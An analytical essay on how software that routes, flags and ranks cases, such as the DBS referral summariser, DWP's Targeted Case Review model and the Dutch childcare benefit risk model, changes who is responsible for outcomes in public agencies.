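# How AI systems that route, flag and prioritise cases change where responsibility sits inside organisations

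## What routing, flagging and ranking do, and what it means to own a decision

Organisations that handle many cases, such as benefit offices, insurers, hospitals, banks and police forces, have always had to sort them before dealing with them. Somebody opened the post, worked out which team each file belonged to, put the odd-looking ones aside and moved the urgent ones to the top. Software now does much of this sorting. Some of it follows rules that a person wrote, and some uses machine learning to derive scores from patterns in past cases. A member of staff usually still signs the final decision.

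People disagree about who owns the outcome under this arrangement. Some hold that the person who signs still owns it. Others think ownership has moved to those who set the rules and thresholds. A third group argues that front-line staff now carry blame for things they do not control, and a fourth that nobody is left who can properly answer for the result. These positions are hard to compare because words like "sorting", "deciding" and "responsible" each have several meanings.

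### One claim, from arrival to action

Routing means sending a case to a particular team, track or procedure. When a welfare agency receives a claim, for example, software might copy the details from the form, match them against the agency's records, and send the claim to the ordinary payments team, the team for self-employed claimants or the fraud investigators. Routing affects who examines the claim and therefore how they examine it. A payments clerk checks a bank statement for a total, while an investigator searches the same statement for income that the claimant did not declare.

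Next the software scores the claim, for example by estimating how likely it is to contain an error. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software flags the claim as an exception that someone should look at. Flagging changes whether anyone looks at a claim, because unflagged claims usually go through with no human check. For most claimants, the score is therefore the only examination their claim gets.

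Prioritisation sets the order in which waiting cases are handled. This affects how long people wait and, if staff never reach the end of the queue, whether anyone opens a case at all. An agency that ranks 1,000 claims and has time to review 100 has in effect set a threshold at the score of the hundredth claim, even though nobody chose that score. The threshold also changes with the number of claims coming in, so a claim that would be reviewed in a quiet week may go unreviewed in a busy one.

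The claim then reaches a reviewer, the member of staff who receives a routed or flagged case and acts on it. The reviewer pays, adjusts or refuses the claim. An override is when the reviewer does something other than what the software recommended.

An older scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, ranks automation on ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. In their model, each function can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, so a system can gather data without human help and still leave every action to people. They also held that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. A clerk who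 used to read every form and now reads only the hundred that arrive with a score attached has a different job.

How the four functions apply to casework depends on which decision is meant. If the decision is whether to pay the claim, the software in the example acquires and analyses information, and people do the rest. But the software performs all four functions if the decision is whether anyone should examine the claim: it collects the data, computes the score, compares the score with the threshold, and puts the claim in the review queue or lets it pass. Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the argument about whether AI "makes decisions" in an organisation comes from people who each have only one of them in mind.

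Official statements tend to focus on the final decision, such as whether to make a payment. The UK government released a batch of records on its algorithmic tools, including a Home Office tool that routes visit-visa applications by complexity and a Treasury tool that triages correspondence. With the release, it stated that trained staff remain behind the ultimate decision-making process in every case. That can be true and still leave out the earlier decisions about how to route and triage cases.

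The rule on which tools need a record is broader, because it includes tools that only influence decisions. In a freedom-of-information case before the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Department for Work and Pensions explained that a record is mandatory for a tool with a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect. UK government guidance applies the same thinking to software that turns images into text. An archive that uses it on old handwritten papers doesn't need a record, but a public service that uses it to digitise paper application forms may need one, because if the software reads some styles of handwriting poorly, people who write that way could be less likely to succeed. In that example, even acquiring information, the first of the four functions, can affect whose applications succeed.

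### Five places for an output

The same score can lead to action more or less directly, and organisations change how they use a score more readily than they rebuild the model that produces it. Most arrangements in use fit one of five levels of directness.

The management report is furthest away. A manager reads that claims from self-employed people have high average scores this month, and might move two staff to that team or rewrite a confusing question on the form. No claim is handled differently because of its own score. Any effect on a claimant comes through a choice that a person made and could explain.

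Closer to the decision, the score or a written summary appears on the case screen, where the reviewer sees it beside the evidence or before it. In principle the reviewer is free to ignore it, but it is harder to forget once seen.

In the third position, the score orders the queue. It has an effect even if nobody reads or believes it, because the reviewer takes the next case. A reviewer who distrusted the order would have to search further down the queue for a better case, with nothing to indicate which one.

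The fourth is a recommended next step with a button that accepts it in one click. Rejecting it often takes more work, such as choosing another option from a menu, typing a reason or asking a supervisor. The person who designed that difference in effort will probably never see a case.

In the last arrangement, staff cannot change the route. The claim goes to the investigators, and the case system has no field for sending it back. An investigator may still have wide discretion over how to investigate, but cannot decide whether this claimant should be under investigation.

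An agency can move a score from the case screen to the queue in an afternoon without changing the model, its measured accuracy or the policy statement that humans make the decisions. Readers can therefore learn little about responsibility from accuracy figures unless they also know where the agency uses the output.

### The summaries at the Disclosure and Barring Service

A recent British example shows how much can depend on even the second of these positions. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a public body, decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Employers and others send it referrals, and caseworkers go through the evidence. The *Disclosure and Barring Service Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) reported that referrals had grown by 9% in a year, that almost 110,000 people were on the barred lists, and that DBS was developing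 an AI tool to summarise referrals.

*An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes from the transparency record that DBS published for the tool in October 2026. One model captions the images in a referral, a second searches the documents, and a third writes a summary that cites a source for every point. For all referrals that arrive through the online portal, the tool attaches the summary when a caseworker first opens the case. About 16 caseworkers do this first look, known as triage. They receive about 1,200 cases a month, or some 75 each, which is three or four every working day. DBS wrote that the caseworkers still review the evidence and "make all decisions as before".

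The tool changes the order in which a caseworker sees material, putting the summary before the evidence, but it neither ranks nor recommends. DBS itself listed over-reliance as a risk. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what it did not point out. DBS's safeguards against it were training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance, all of which depend on how people behave.

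The tool also checks the summary automatically for inaccuracies. One check tests whether each statement follows from the available evidence, and another tests whether it stays within the text that the search step retrieved. Illingworth points out that if the search misses a page, the summary can omit what was on it and still pass both checks, with citations that all work, because it is faithful to what the search did find. This seems right, and follows from the design as DBS described it. How often such omissions happen is unknown. DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of at most 60 pages each, then on roughly 140 real cases, and Illingworth found no published accuracy figure. But Illingworth goes too far in treating the summary as a decision that nobody needs to read the pages, because DBS requires its caseworkers to check them. It is unclear how thoroughly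 they do this when they have a tidy summary and several files to clear in a day.

An omission at this point would also be unusually hard to discover. DBS describes a typical process of five stages, from an initial assessment to the barring decision, and it closes the case at any stage where it sees too little reason to go on. If DBS is minded to bar someone, it sends them the material it relied on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so a person whom the summary made look worse than they are would have a strong motive to correct it. When DBS closes a case early, it writes to tell the referred person that it will take no further action, and that person has little reason to complain. DBS does measure what it calls the barring quality rate of closures, which was 99.94% in 2025–26 against a target of 99.75%. Comparing that rate with the rate for the tool's first full year might be informative,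 provided that whoever checks the closures reads the original documents rather than the summary.

DBS says in its public guidance that its caseworkers decide who goes on the barred lists. In its description of the process, it says its Board is "ultimately responsible" for all decisions. These statements are compatible because they refer to different kinds of responsibility.

### Four senses of responsibility

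In the simplest sense, being responsible for an outcome means having caused it, as a storm can be responsible for a flood. Software can be responsible in this sense too, but causing an outcome does not by itself imply fault. When software sorts a caseload, the causes of an outcome include the people who chose the data for the model, the manager who set the threshold, the director who decided the number of reviewers, and the reviewer who opened the file.

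Responsibility can also mean having a task. The caseworker at DBS is responsible for the barring decision in the sense that making it is their job. A job description, a delegation scheme or a statute assigns such tasks before anything has gone right or wrong. The named owner of a decision is the person identified as responsible for it in the organisation's records or in law, and normally has responsibility in this sense.

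A third sense of owning a decision is having to account for its outcome. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, formal or informal, because without it the actor is only supplying information. On this definition, a published transparency record is not yet accountability. A forum can use it, but no particular body has to read it, question it or judge anyone by it.

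Accountability in this sense means explaining conduct afterwards. It is narrower than control, which includes the orders, budgets and rules that steer conduct beforehand. Accountability and control can fall to different people. A minister answers to parliament for a clerk's mistake even without having known of the file, and the DBS Board is in a similar position with its caseworkers.

Bovens calls this the hierarchical approach. It is one of four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. A forum can also hold the organisation as a whole to account, so that it does not have to find out which official did what. It can pick any member and make them answer for everyone, though Bovens finds that hard to reconcile with ordinary moral judgement outside small collegiate bodies such as cabinets.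 Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens regards this individual approach as by far the most morally adequate, but it also needs the most information. Software may help by logging who set a threshold and when, but it may equally get in the way if nobody can reconstruct why a claim received its score.

Finally, blaming someone means judging that they acted wrongly, while holding them liable means making them bear a legal consequence, such as paying compensation. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong itself, so liability alone does not show that someone deserves blame.

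Philosophers usually set two conditions for fair blame, and both go back to Aristotle's discussion of voluntary action. The first is control, which means the person could have acted differently in a way that would have made a difference. The second is knowledge, which means the person knew, or ought to have known, what they were doing and what was likely to come of it. Ignorance therefore excuses people only when it is not their fault.

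Both conditions, control and knowledge, come in degrees. For a reviewer, control means having the authority and the time to depart from a route or recommendation. A right of override is worth less when using it takes twenty minutes and the supervisor counts closed cases. Knowledge means seeing the evidence and having some idea of what a score reflects and what it leaves out. A reviewer who opens a flagged claim may meet both conditions reasonably well for that claim, but meets neither for a claim that never reached their screen. The manager who set the threshold has a great deal of control over how many claims of each kind go unexamined, but no knowledge of any single claimant.

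### A thousand claims a week

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims a week, 50 of which contain a serious error. It has staff to review 100. Software scores every claim, and the reviewers take the 100 with the highest scores. Of those, 30 contain a serious error. Assume for now that reviewers find every error in the claims they open.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
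| Reviewed (the top 100) | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not reviewed | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system is useful because the ranking helps reviewers find 30 errors a week, compared with about five if they drew 100 claims at random. An unreviewed claim has about a 2% chance of containing a serious error, against 30% for a reviewed one. But every week 70 people with correct claims go through a review, which may mean a delay or a demand for more documents, and 20 serious errors go unnoticed, which adds up to more than 1,000 a year.

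Of the 70 correct claims that staff review, 50 are reviewed because the agency chose to carry out 100 reviews. There are only 50 errors to find, so even a perfect ranking would leave 50 correct claims among the 100. The other 20 are reviewed because the ranking placed 20 errors too low, which left room for correct claims in the top 100. A better model or more reviewers would reduce the number of missed errors, but different people in the agency decide on the model and on the number of reviewers.

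It is hard to say who owns the 70. A reviewer opened each file, had the task of checking it and could see the evidence, but did not choose the claimant and may have done nothing wrong. The 20 are harder still, since no reviewer opened them. The agency's records may name an owner for each payment, perhaps an official who approved it along with hundreds of others. The manager who set the number of reviews at 100 knew, or could have found out, that some errors would get through, but not which ones. The people who built the model may work for a supplier and may never have heard how many errors it misses. The agency as a whole can be made to account for both groups, which at least gives a claimant somewhere to send a complaint, but that does not settle which of these people, if any, should have acted differently.

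## The view that the official who signs still owns the decision

On one view, scoring software has not changed who owns the agency's 70 reviews of correct claims and its 20 missed errors. The official who signs the decision on a claim owns it, just as when there was only a paper file. The British, New Zealand and Australian governments all describe their use of AI in roughly these terms, and there are good arguments for doing so.

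### Authority to decide

Statutes usually give an office-holder the power to stop someone's benefit or refuse them a licence, and the office-holder may act through authorised staff. Software holds no office, so a high score beside a claim has about as much legal force as a colleague's opinion, and the claimant's entitlement does not change until an authorised person acts. If that person decides badly, the score is a poor defence, because the people who built the model had no power over the claim.

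New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation takes this view in *Responsible AI in Action*, its guidance for regulators. It wants authorised decision-makers, "not automated systems", to make every decision that affects rights, obligations or public trust, and says that they and their organisations remain accountable. It also expects them to understand the system well enough to know where its output is untrustworthy, and to be able to defend their decisions independently of what the AI suggested.

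Australia's approach is more tentative. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* says government agencies "should consider" ways to keep "the agency itself, or the relevant decision-maker" responsible when AI analyses data or recommends an outcome. Designers should ask whether the decision-maker can override the system and whether the design makes them consider everything the law requires. If a statute obliges an official to weigh a claimant's health, for example, the official does not meet that duty by agreeing with a score that leaves health out.

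Both governments name the organisation and the individual as possible owners of the decision, but neither explains how to divide responsibility between them. Their documents are guidance on what should happen, so they show the governments' position but provide little evidence of how staff behave.

### Sorting before software

Before software sorted claims, clerks did, and their sorting also influenced what happened next, as did the managers who told them what counted as odd. But if an investigator wrongly refused a claim, the investigator was responsible for the refusal. On this argument, software has taken over the clerks' job, and the investigator still makes the decision.

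The history of Targeted Case Review, a programme in which the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks whether existing Universal Credit awards are correct, gives this some support. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age. According to DWP's *TCR Update* (2022), a paper for the programme's board, the first 37 reviewers started on randomly selected cases. From June 2022 they were to test cases that a separate unit, the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, had identified with its own risk rules. Owen Stevens, in *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a February 2024 article for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, described that unit's methods as automation and data matching, and concluded that the reviews did not yet seem to use machine learning. So reviewers were working on cases selected by another unit's software well before DWP tried a machine-learning model.

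The comparison with clerks is limited because a clerk's bad habit affects only that clerk's files, and a colleague may have the opposite habit. A threshold applies in the same way to every claim in the country. This was also true of fixed risk rules, so it isn't an objection to machine learning in particular. But with a learned model, there may be no one in the department who can explain why a given claim scored highly.

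Holders of the view add that a flag only opens an inquiry. The reviewer asks for documents, and a claimant whose papers are in order keeps the award. Making one official clearly responsible for the decision at the end of the inquiry also gives that official a reason to read the file, which they would lack if they believed the system had already decided. This part of the argument depends on how often reviewers depart from a system's output, which is an empirical question.

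A clear owner also gives the claimant someone to challenge. Stevens explains that once DWP has decided on entitlement, the claimant can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal. He mentions an earlier exercise in which DWP reviewed awards from the pandemic and applied a blanket policy of correcting them retrospectively. Claimants successfully challenged some of the resulting decisions at a tribunal, and DWP did not try to take those cases further. This seems to me the best practical argument for the view, because there was a definite decision that the department had to defend and a tribunal could overturn.

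### The trial in Targeted Case Review

In November 2026 DWP confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose which Universal Credit claims go to Targeted Case Review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that Dame Sarah Healey, the permanent secretary (the department's most senior civil servant), said the model was meant to help officials prioritise cases and that human judgement remained at the centre. A spokesperson added that decisions on the selected cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff".

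DWP had given a similar assurance in January 2024, when Healey's predecessor, Sir Peter Schofield, told MPs that a human always made the final decision on whether to launch a fraud investigation, according to Freedom News' *DWP bring in discriminatory AI to detect 'fraud'* (2024). Schofield was describing how an investigation is opened, whereas the spokesperson was describing what happens to a case after it is selected. Fraud investigations and case reviews are separate processes, so this needn't mean that DWP has retreated, but the 2026 wording leaves room for a model to strongly influence who gets reviewed.

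The view also affects how officials answer questions. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. If only the final human decision counts, there are no AI referrals to report. The reply is compatible with the trial, since a case review is not a fraud investigation, and with a model that DWP has used since May 2022 to flag risky requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, since the flagged requests go to a caseworker. But an MP who missed the word "directly" could easily have concluded that no model was picking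 out claims for checking.

The spokesperson credited Targeted Case Review with saving £1.7 billion. That figure is for the reviews as a whole, not a result of the trial, and it includes a forecast. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, explained in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that DWP counts the past overpayments it finds plus an estimate of the future ones it prevents. By March 2025 staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, or about £500 per review, and DWP expected the total to reach £13.6 billion by March 2030.

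Having someone who answers for such figures does help. In December 2025, according to UK Parliament's transcript, Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, that the Budget had funded the reviews for another year. He also said the programme had initially returned about seven pounds for every pound spent. He later corrected the second claim in writing, saying that DWP had "initially expected" that return.

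The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, has been the main critic of the trial. IBTimes UK reported the Lab's finding that only 21% of reviews identify payment errors, so roughly four in five people go through an intrusive check that finds no error. The Lab also said that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and non-UK claimants. The National Audit Office confirms this for older claimants and non-UK nationals in the case of the advances model. No official test covers disability, because DWP had enough data to analyse only one protected characteristic, age.

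The 21% is close to the auditor's own figure. In 2024–25 reviewers found that 20% of the claims they checked were incorrect, against the 24% DWP had expected. DWP also found errors in 24% of a random sample that it tested separately. Taken at face value, targeting did slightly worse than random selection. DWP replied that the comparison is unfair, because its random test counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for large ones. That is a reasonable point, but it would be more convincing with a random sample checked by the same methods as the reviews. Tech Monitor's *DWP's fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* describes an earlier hearing at which the MP Jonathan Djanogly asked why DWP should spend the money if choosing at random gave the same result. Neil Couling, the senior official responsible, answered that AI could achieve a higher hit rate.

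The National Audit Office reports that the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP's) advances model was about three times better at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. Hit rates like this measure how well DWP chose the cases, so a reviewer who correctly finds nothing wrong with four out of five claims has not made a mistake.

Even on the selected cases, it is unclear who counts as "a DWP member of staff". By January 2025 a contractor, TP, had around 2,600 full-time-equivalent agents carrying out reviews. If the spokesperson's assurance holds for those cases too, an agent may go through a claimant's bank statements while a civil servant makes the decision. Whether owning the decision keeps that civil servant careful depends on how much of the evidence they look at themselves.

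### The 100 claims and the other 900

Suppose the reviewers in the agency with 1,000 claims a week correctly decide and sign all 100 of their claims. The agency has still put 70 people through a review they did not need and paid 20 seriously wrong claims.

The view is fair to the reviewers, who did their job. But it does not explain why they received those 100 claims, even though they would miss about 25 of the 30 errors they correct each week if the claims were drawn at random. An official's name may be on each of the other 900 payments, but that alone is not enough to blame the official fairly for a claim no one examined.

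A flag can matter whatever the official decides, because a review can do harm however it ends. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old Bristol woman it calls Jane. Her first review ran from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. DWP began another less than three months later and apologised, because it is supposed to leave six months between reviews. It restarted that review in March 2026 and opened another in November, again too soon. Her GP had warned the department that she was a suicide risk.

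Nothing in the article indicates that a model chose Jane's claim, and her first review did find an overpayment. The harm she describes came largely from being reviewed repeatedly, and better decisions at the end of each review would not have prevented the next one. The Independent Case Examiner, a complaints body, twice upheld her complaints, with payments of £250 and £100. But its findings concerned wrong advice about service charges and DWP's failure to act on her requests to speak to its welfare team.

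Challenging a selection is much harder than challenging a decision. Stevens points out that a claimant has no right of appeal even against the suspension of an award during a review, and would have to seek judicial review. Claimants may not know about the software. Asked in January 2025 whether DWP tells claimants that it uses machine learning to flag cases, a minister referred to the department's Personal Information Charter, a general document (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). DWP also keeps some of the trial model's criteria confidential to stop people gaming them. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and raised significant questions about whether DWP can keep the process fair.

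### Selection as a separate act

Defenders of the view can reply that choosing which claims to check is a management decision with its own owner, separate from deciding any of the claims, and that the official who signs was never meant to answer for it. For example, a tax office that decides to audit more restaurants this year has not decided any restaurant's tax bill.

DWP is organised much like this. Under the 2022 board paper, one directorate held the risk rules, and the review project had its own board and director. Couling answered to MPs for the project. Healey said DWP would consider alternatives if the trial model did not perform as expected. In its *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), the department weighed the statistical differences between groups alongside other factors itself rather than leaving this to caseworkers.

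The reply is good, but it involves a large concession, because there are now two decisions with two owners and "a member of staff always decides" is true of only one of them. New Zealand's guidance has the same gap. The Ministry for Regulation lists triage and flagging among the lower-risk uses of AI, and compliance assessments among those where human involvement matters most, yet in a programme like Targeted Case Review the flag starts the compliance assessment.

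The arguments for a clear owner are also weaker when a model selects cases for review. The official who approves the model approves a rule, so perhaps no authorised person ever decides that Jane's claim should be reviewed again. That official sees savings and hit rates instead of claimants, and works under different pressures from a reviewer. Couling told MPs that he was "resisting the urges of lots of people around me to go faster". Auditors and parliamentary committees can question him about the programme, but an individual claimant cannot appeal against his choices.

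Some of those choices are substantial. After finding that the advances model referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review, DWP concluded that it was still reasonable and proportionate to keep using it. DWP told MPs that by December 2025 its agents had reviewed and rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests the model had identified. The agents may have been right every time, but they could not have discovered the over-referral from individual requests, because it only shows up in the totals. They also had no power to switch the model off.

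## The view that responsibility moves to those who set the rules and thresholds

DWP's senior officials, unlike its agents, could switch off the advances model. A rival view holds those officials and the people who built the model responsible for much of what happens to claimants. Front-line staff used to have most of the discretion, the freedom to choose between outcomes that the law leaves open. Software has moved much of that discretion to the people who design the process, and on this view responsibility should move with it. The view can apply even when reviewers are careful and the software decides nothing alone.

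### From the counter to the system

Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, described the older arrangement in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Police officers, teachers and welfare workers have too many cases, too little time and rules that do not settle every situation. They develop routines to cope, and Lipsky argued that those routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For instance, a law may reserve a benefit for people who are looking for work, but a welfare worker decides whether an applicant has looked hard enough. According to Chang and Brewer (2022), Lipsky considered such discretion inevitable and attributed it more to the dilemmas of the job than to officials' own preferences.

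Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that staff in large agencies that process thousands of similar cases had lost much of their discretion to computers. In one of their examples, the Dutch student grants office, officials once judged for themselves whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They might give a woman less because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department refused grants to students he saw arriving by car. Bovens and Zouridis call an office like this a street-level bureaucracy, in which officials handle each case from start to finish.

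The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, so the rules became more detailed as it automated more. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. This is a screen-level bureaucracy, where staff work on cases through software that leaves them little discretion. After a new law in 1986, clerks mostly typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. From about 1996 the office moved towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which nobody handles routine cases and the key staff are those who design and connect the computer systems.

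Traffic fines changed faster. Dutch police officers used to choose between giving a speeding driver a warning or a ticket, and if the driver did not pay, a prosecutor and then a judge could review the circumstances. Since 1990, a central agency's computers have sent out fixed fines, mostly based on camera images. Under the new law, prosecutors could no longer reduce the fine of a driver who showed that a road sign had been missing.

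Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits in this, since officials who do not decide cases cannot let their prejudices affect the outcome. But somebody has to turn the law into computer instructions, which means choosing definitions and giving vague terms an exact meaning. They regarded system designers, legal staff and IT experts as the successors of Lipsky's street-level officials, because their choices also determine what a policy means in practice. The designers of the student grants system, for example, built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court did not accept.

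Both examples end in full automation, whereas organisations that flag and rank cases usually keep a person at the end. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) describe something closer to that arrangement in *Automated Discretion*. Computers decided some 90% of the 11 million income tax returns that the Dutch filed each year, they report, and officials handled the rest, which predefined fraud-risk rules had picked out. They also attribute a large share of the new discretion to data analysts, because they look for the patterns that will count as signs of fraud. At the traffic fines agency, they describe a small group of software developers in a separate building who propose changes to the system and steer much of its development, though they have no formal authority.

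Some research disputes that discretion has moved. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that front-line staff in such agencies still interpret rules and make choices, though less visibly. Where discretion has moved, accountability may not have moved with it. Van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis (2018) argued in a Dutch law journal that the hierarchical, judicial and political controls of the street-level era are no longer enough. If they are right, the people with the most discretion may face the least scrutiny from courts and parliaments.

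### Why a threshold is a policy

The agency with 1,000 claims a week has to decide which to review. Suppose a review costs 50 in staff time and a missed serious error costs 1,000. A claim is then worth reviewing if it has at least a 5% chance of containing a serious error, because 5% of 1,000 is 50. In general, the break-even chance is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed error.

Suppose also that the scores are accurate probabilities and that 250 of this week's claims reach 5%. Staff can review only 100, so the other 150 go through unreviewed, although by the agency's own figures each is worth reviewing. Nobody looks at any of the 150 and decides to let it pass. They go unreviewed because of a staffing budget that someone may have approved months earlier without looking at any claims.

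On average, at least seven or eight of the 20 serious errors that the agency misses each week would be among those 150 claims. The budget also implies a cost for each missed error. If the hundredth claim has a 10% chance of error, then by stopping there the agency acts as if a missed error cost only 500, half the official figure, because 50 is 10% of 500. An official who proposed that reduction in writing would have to defend it, but leaving reviewer posts vacant can have the same effect without anyone noticing that there is a decision to defend.

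The 5% threshold is also a policy choice, even before the agency considers its budget, because it depends on whose costs the agency counts. Suppose a review costs a claimant whose claim is correct another 50 in delay, lost time and worry. For a claim with error probability *p*, the expected cost of a review is then 50 + 50 × (1 − *p*), and the expected saving is 1,000 × *p*. These are equal when *p* is 100/1,050, which raises the break-even probability to about 9.5%. The agency cannot determine from data on past errors whether to include the claimant's 50, or whether an overpayment it can recover later is as bad as an underpayment that leaves a family short of rent.

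Whoever sets these numbers makes the kind of choice that Lipsky found counter staff making, but makes it for every claimant at once. Even without considering how long people wait in the queue, this is a strong argument that those who set thresholds have a responsibility of their own. It leaves open whether the reviewers lose any of theirs.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Supporters of this view can point to the well-documented case of the Dutch childcare benefit, which reimburses parents for part of their childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. The government pays in advance and reclaims any excess later. Toeslagen, then the benefits division of the tax authorities, ran the scheme and came under growing political pressure from 2011 to find fraud. Officials demanded tens of thousands of euros back from some families, and a missing signature on a childcare contract could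 be enough to trigger a demand. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the risk classification model that Toeslagen used to choose applications for review. Its developers compared correct and incorrect past applications, and the model used several dozen risk factors. An application gained points for each factor it met, with more points for weightier factors. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Reviewers received the highest-scoring applications, while low-scoring ones went through automatically.

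The reviewers had the power to label an applicant a fraudster, but Amnesty International reports that nobody told them why an application had scored highly. They might have had good reasons for their decision about a childcare contract, but they could not know whether citizenship had contributed to the file's selection, so they could not correct for it. It would be unfair to blame them for the selection, because they neither controlled it nor knew the reasons for it.

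A simpler threshold applied later in the process. If a parent already had the fraud label and owed more than €3,000, officials by default added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the tax authorities used the €3,000 threshold solely to process thousands of instalment requests faster. The threshold involved no machine learning, but whoever chose it decided how a large number of families would have to repay their debts.

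It is harder to say who chose the model's indicators. Amnesty International attributes the assumptions behind the nationality indicator to "the designer, developer and/or user of the system", which covers almost everyone involved. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was more definite about legal responsibility. Its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found that the indicator was discriminatory, and also unlawful because a less intrusive form of processing was possible. The report held the minister of finance responsible as the controller, the legal term for whoever determines why and how an organisation uses personal data.

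Other consequences fell on ministers and the organisation. The regulator imposed a fine in December 2021. That month the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, reminded parliament of having endorsed the regulator's conclusions. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024 that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. On criminal liability, Amnesty International cites a January 2021 article in the newspaper *Trouw* reporting that prosecutors would not investigate the tax authorities. Legal and political responsibility therefore moved above the reviewers, but to the top of the hierarchy rather than to whoever had put citizenship into the model.

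*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an internal study by Toeslagen, examines the part reviewers played. Between April 2013 and November 2019 the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for housing benefit. Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. Strict rules make more applications count as wrong, and in 2021 the government conceded that officials had, in hindsight, applied the rules too strictly. The high rate is therefore weak evidence that the model worked well. The strict rules may also have shaped the model, since its developers worked from past applications that officials had judged incorrect.

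Staff who had not handled the original cases then compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 from other kinds of check. They found no sign that the original reviewers had treated the model's cases more harshly. Reviewers telephoned someone in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. When a childcare applicant did not fully answer a request for information, reviewers sent a reminder in 71 of the model's 221 cases and 14 of the 197 comparison cases. In the rest, Toeslagen cut or stopped the benefit without sending a reminder.

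Two outside professors checked the study's design and results, but the comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable, and the one for childcare consisted of parents with large benefits, whom Toeslagen also regarded as high-risk. Similar treatment of both groups is therefore not evidence of fair treatment, though it does suggest that the model affected who went through a harsh process more than how harsh the process was. Selection could also harm claimants before any reviewer had reached a view. Amnesty International writes that payments were suspended immediately, whereas according to the Toeslagen study, new applicants had to wait for their money but existing claimants kept their previous amount during the review.

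The model was therefore a smaller part of the scandal than its reputation suggests. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected, the state has recognised about 5,500, or 7%, as victims of the scandal. By mid-2021, some 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Officials also selected people themselves. For example, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they searched their databases and investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important aspect of what happened.

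The case therefore shows that those who made and enforced the strict rules did much of the harm. They included legislators and senior officials as well as technical staff. The case is weaker evidence that the model's designers took over responsibility from front-line staff, because some front-line staff used a good deal of discretion and used it badly.

### Four hands on one threshold

This view assumes that the people who set the thresholds can be identified. In the agency with 1,000 claims, the working threshold is the score of the hundredth claim, and at least four parties help to set it. A vendor builds the model that turns data into scores. The agency's data team decides what counts as a serious error in the past cases from which the model learns. An operations manager decides how thorough reviews should be, and if they took half as long, staff could do 200. A budget holder decides how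 many reviewers to pay. Each can truthfully say that they did not choose the threshold, and each may have acted reasonably given what the others had already decided.

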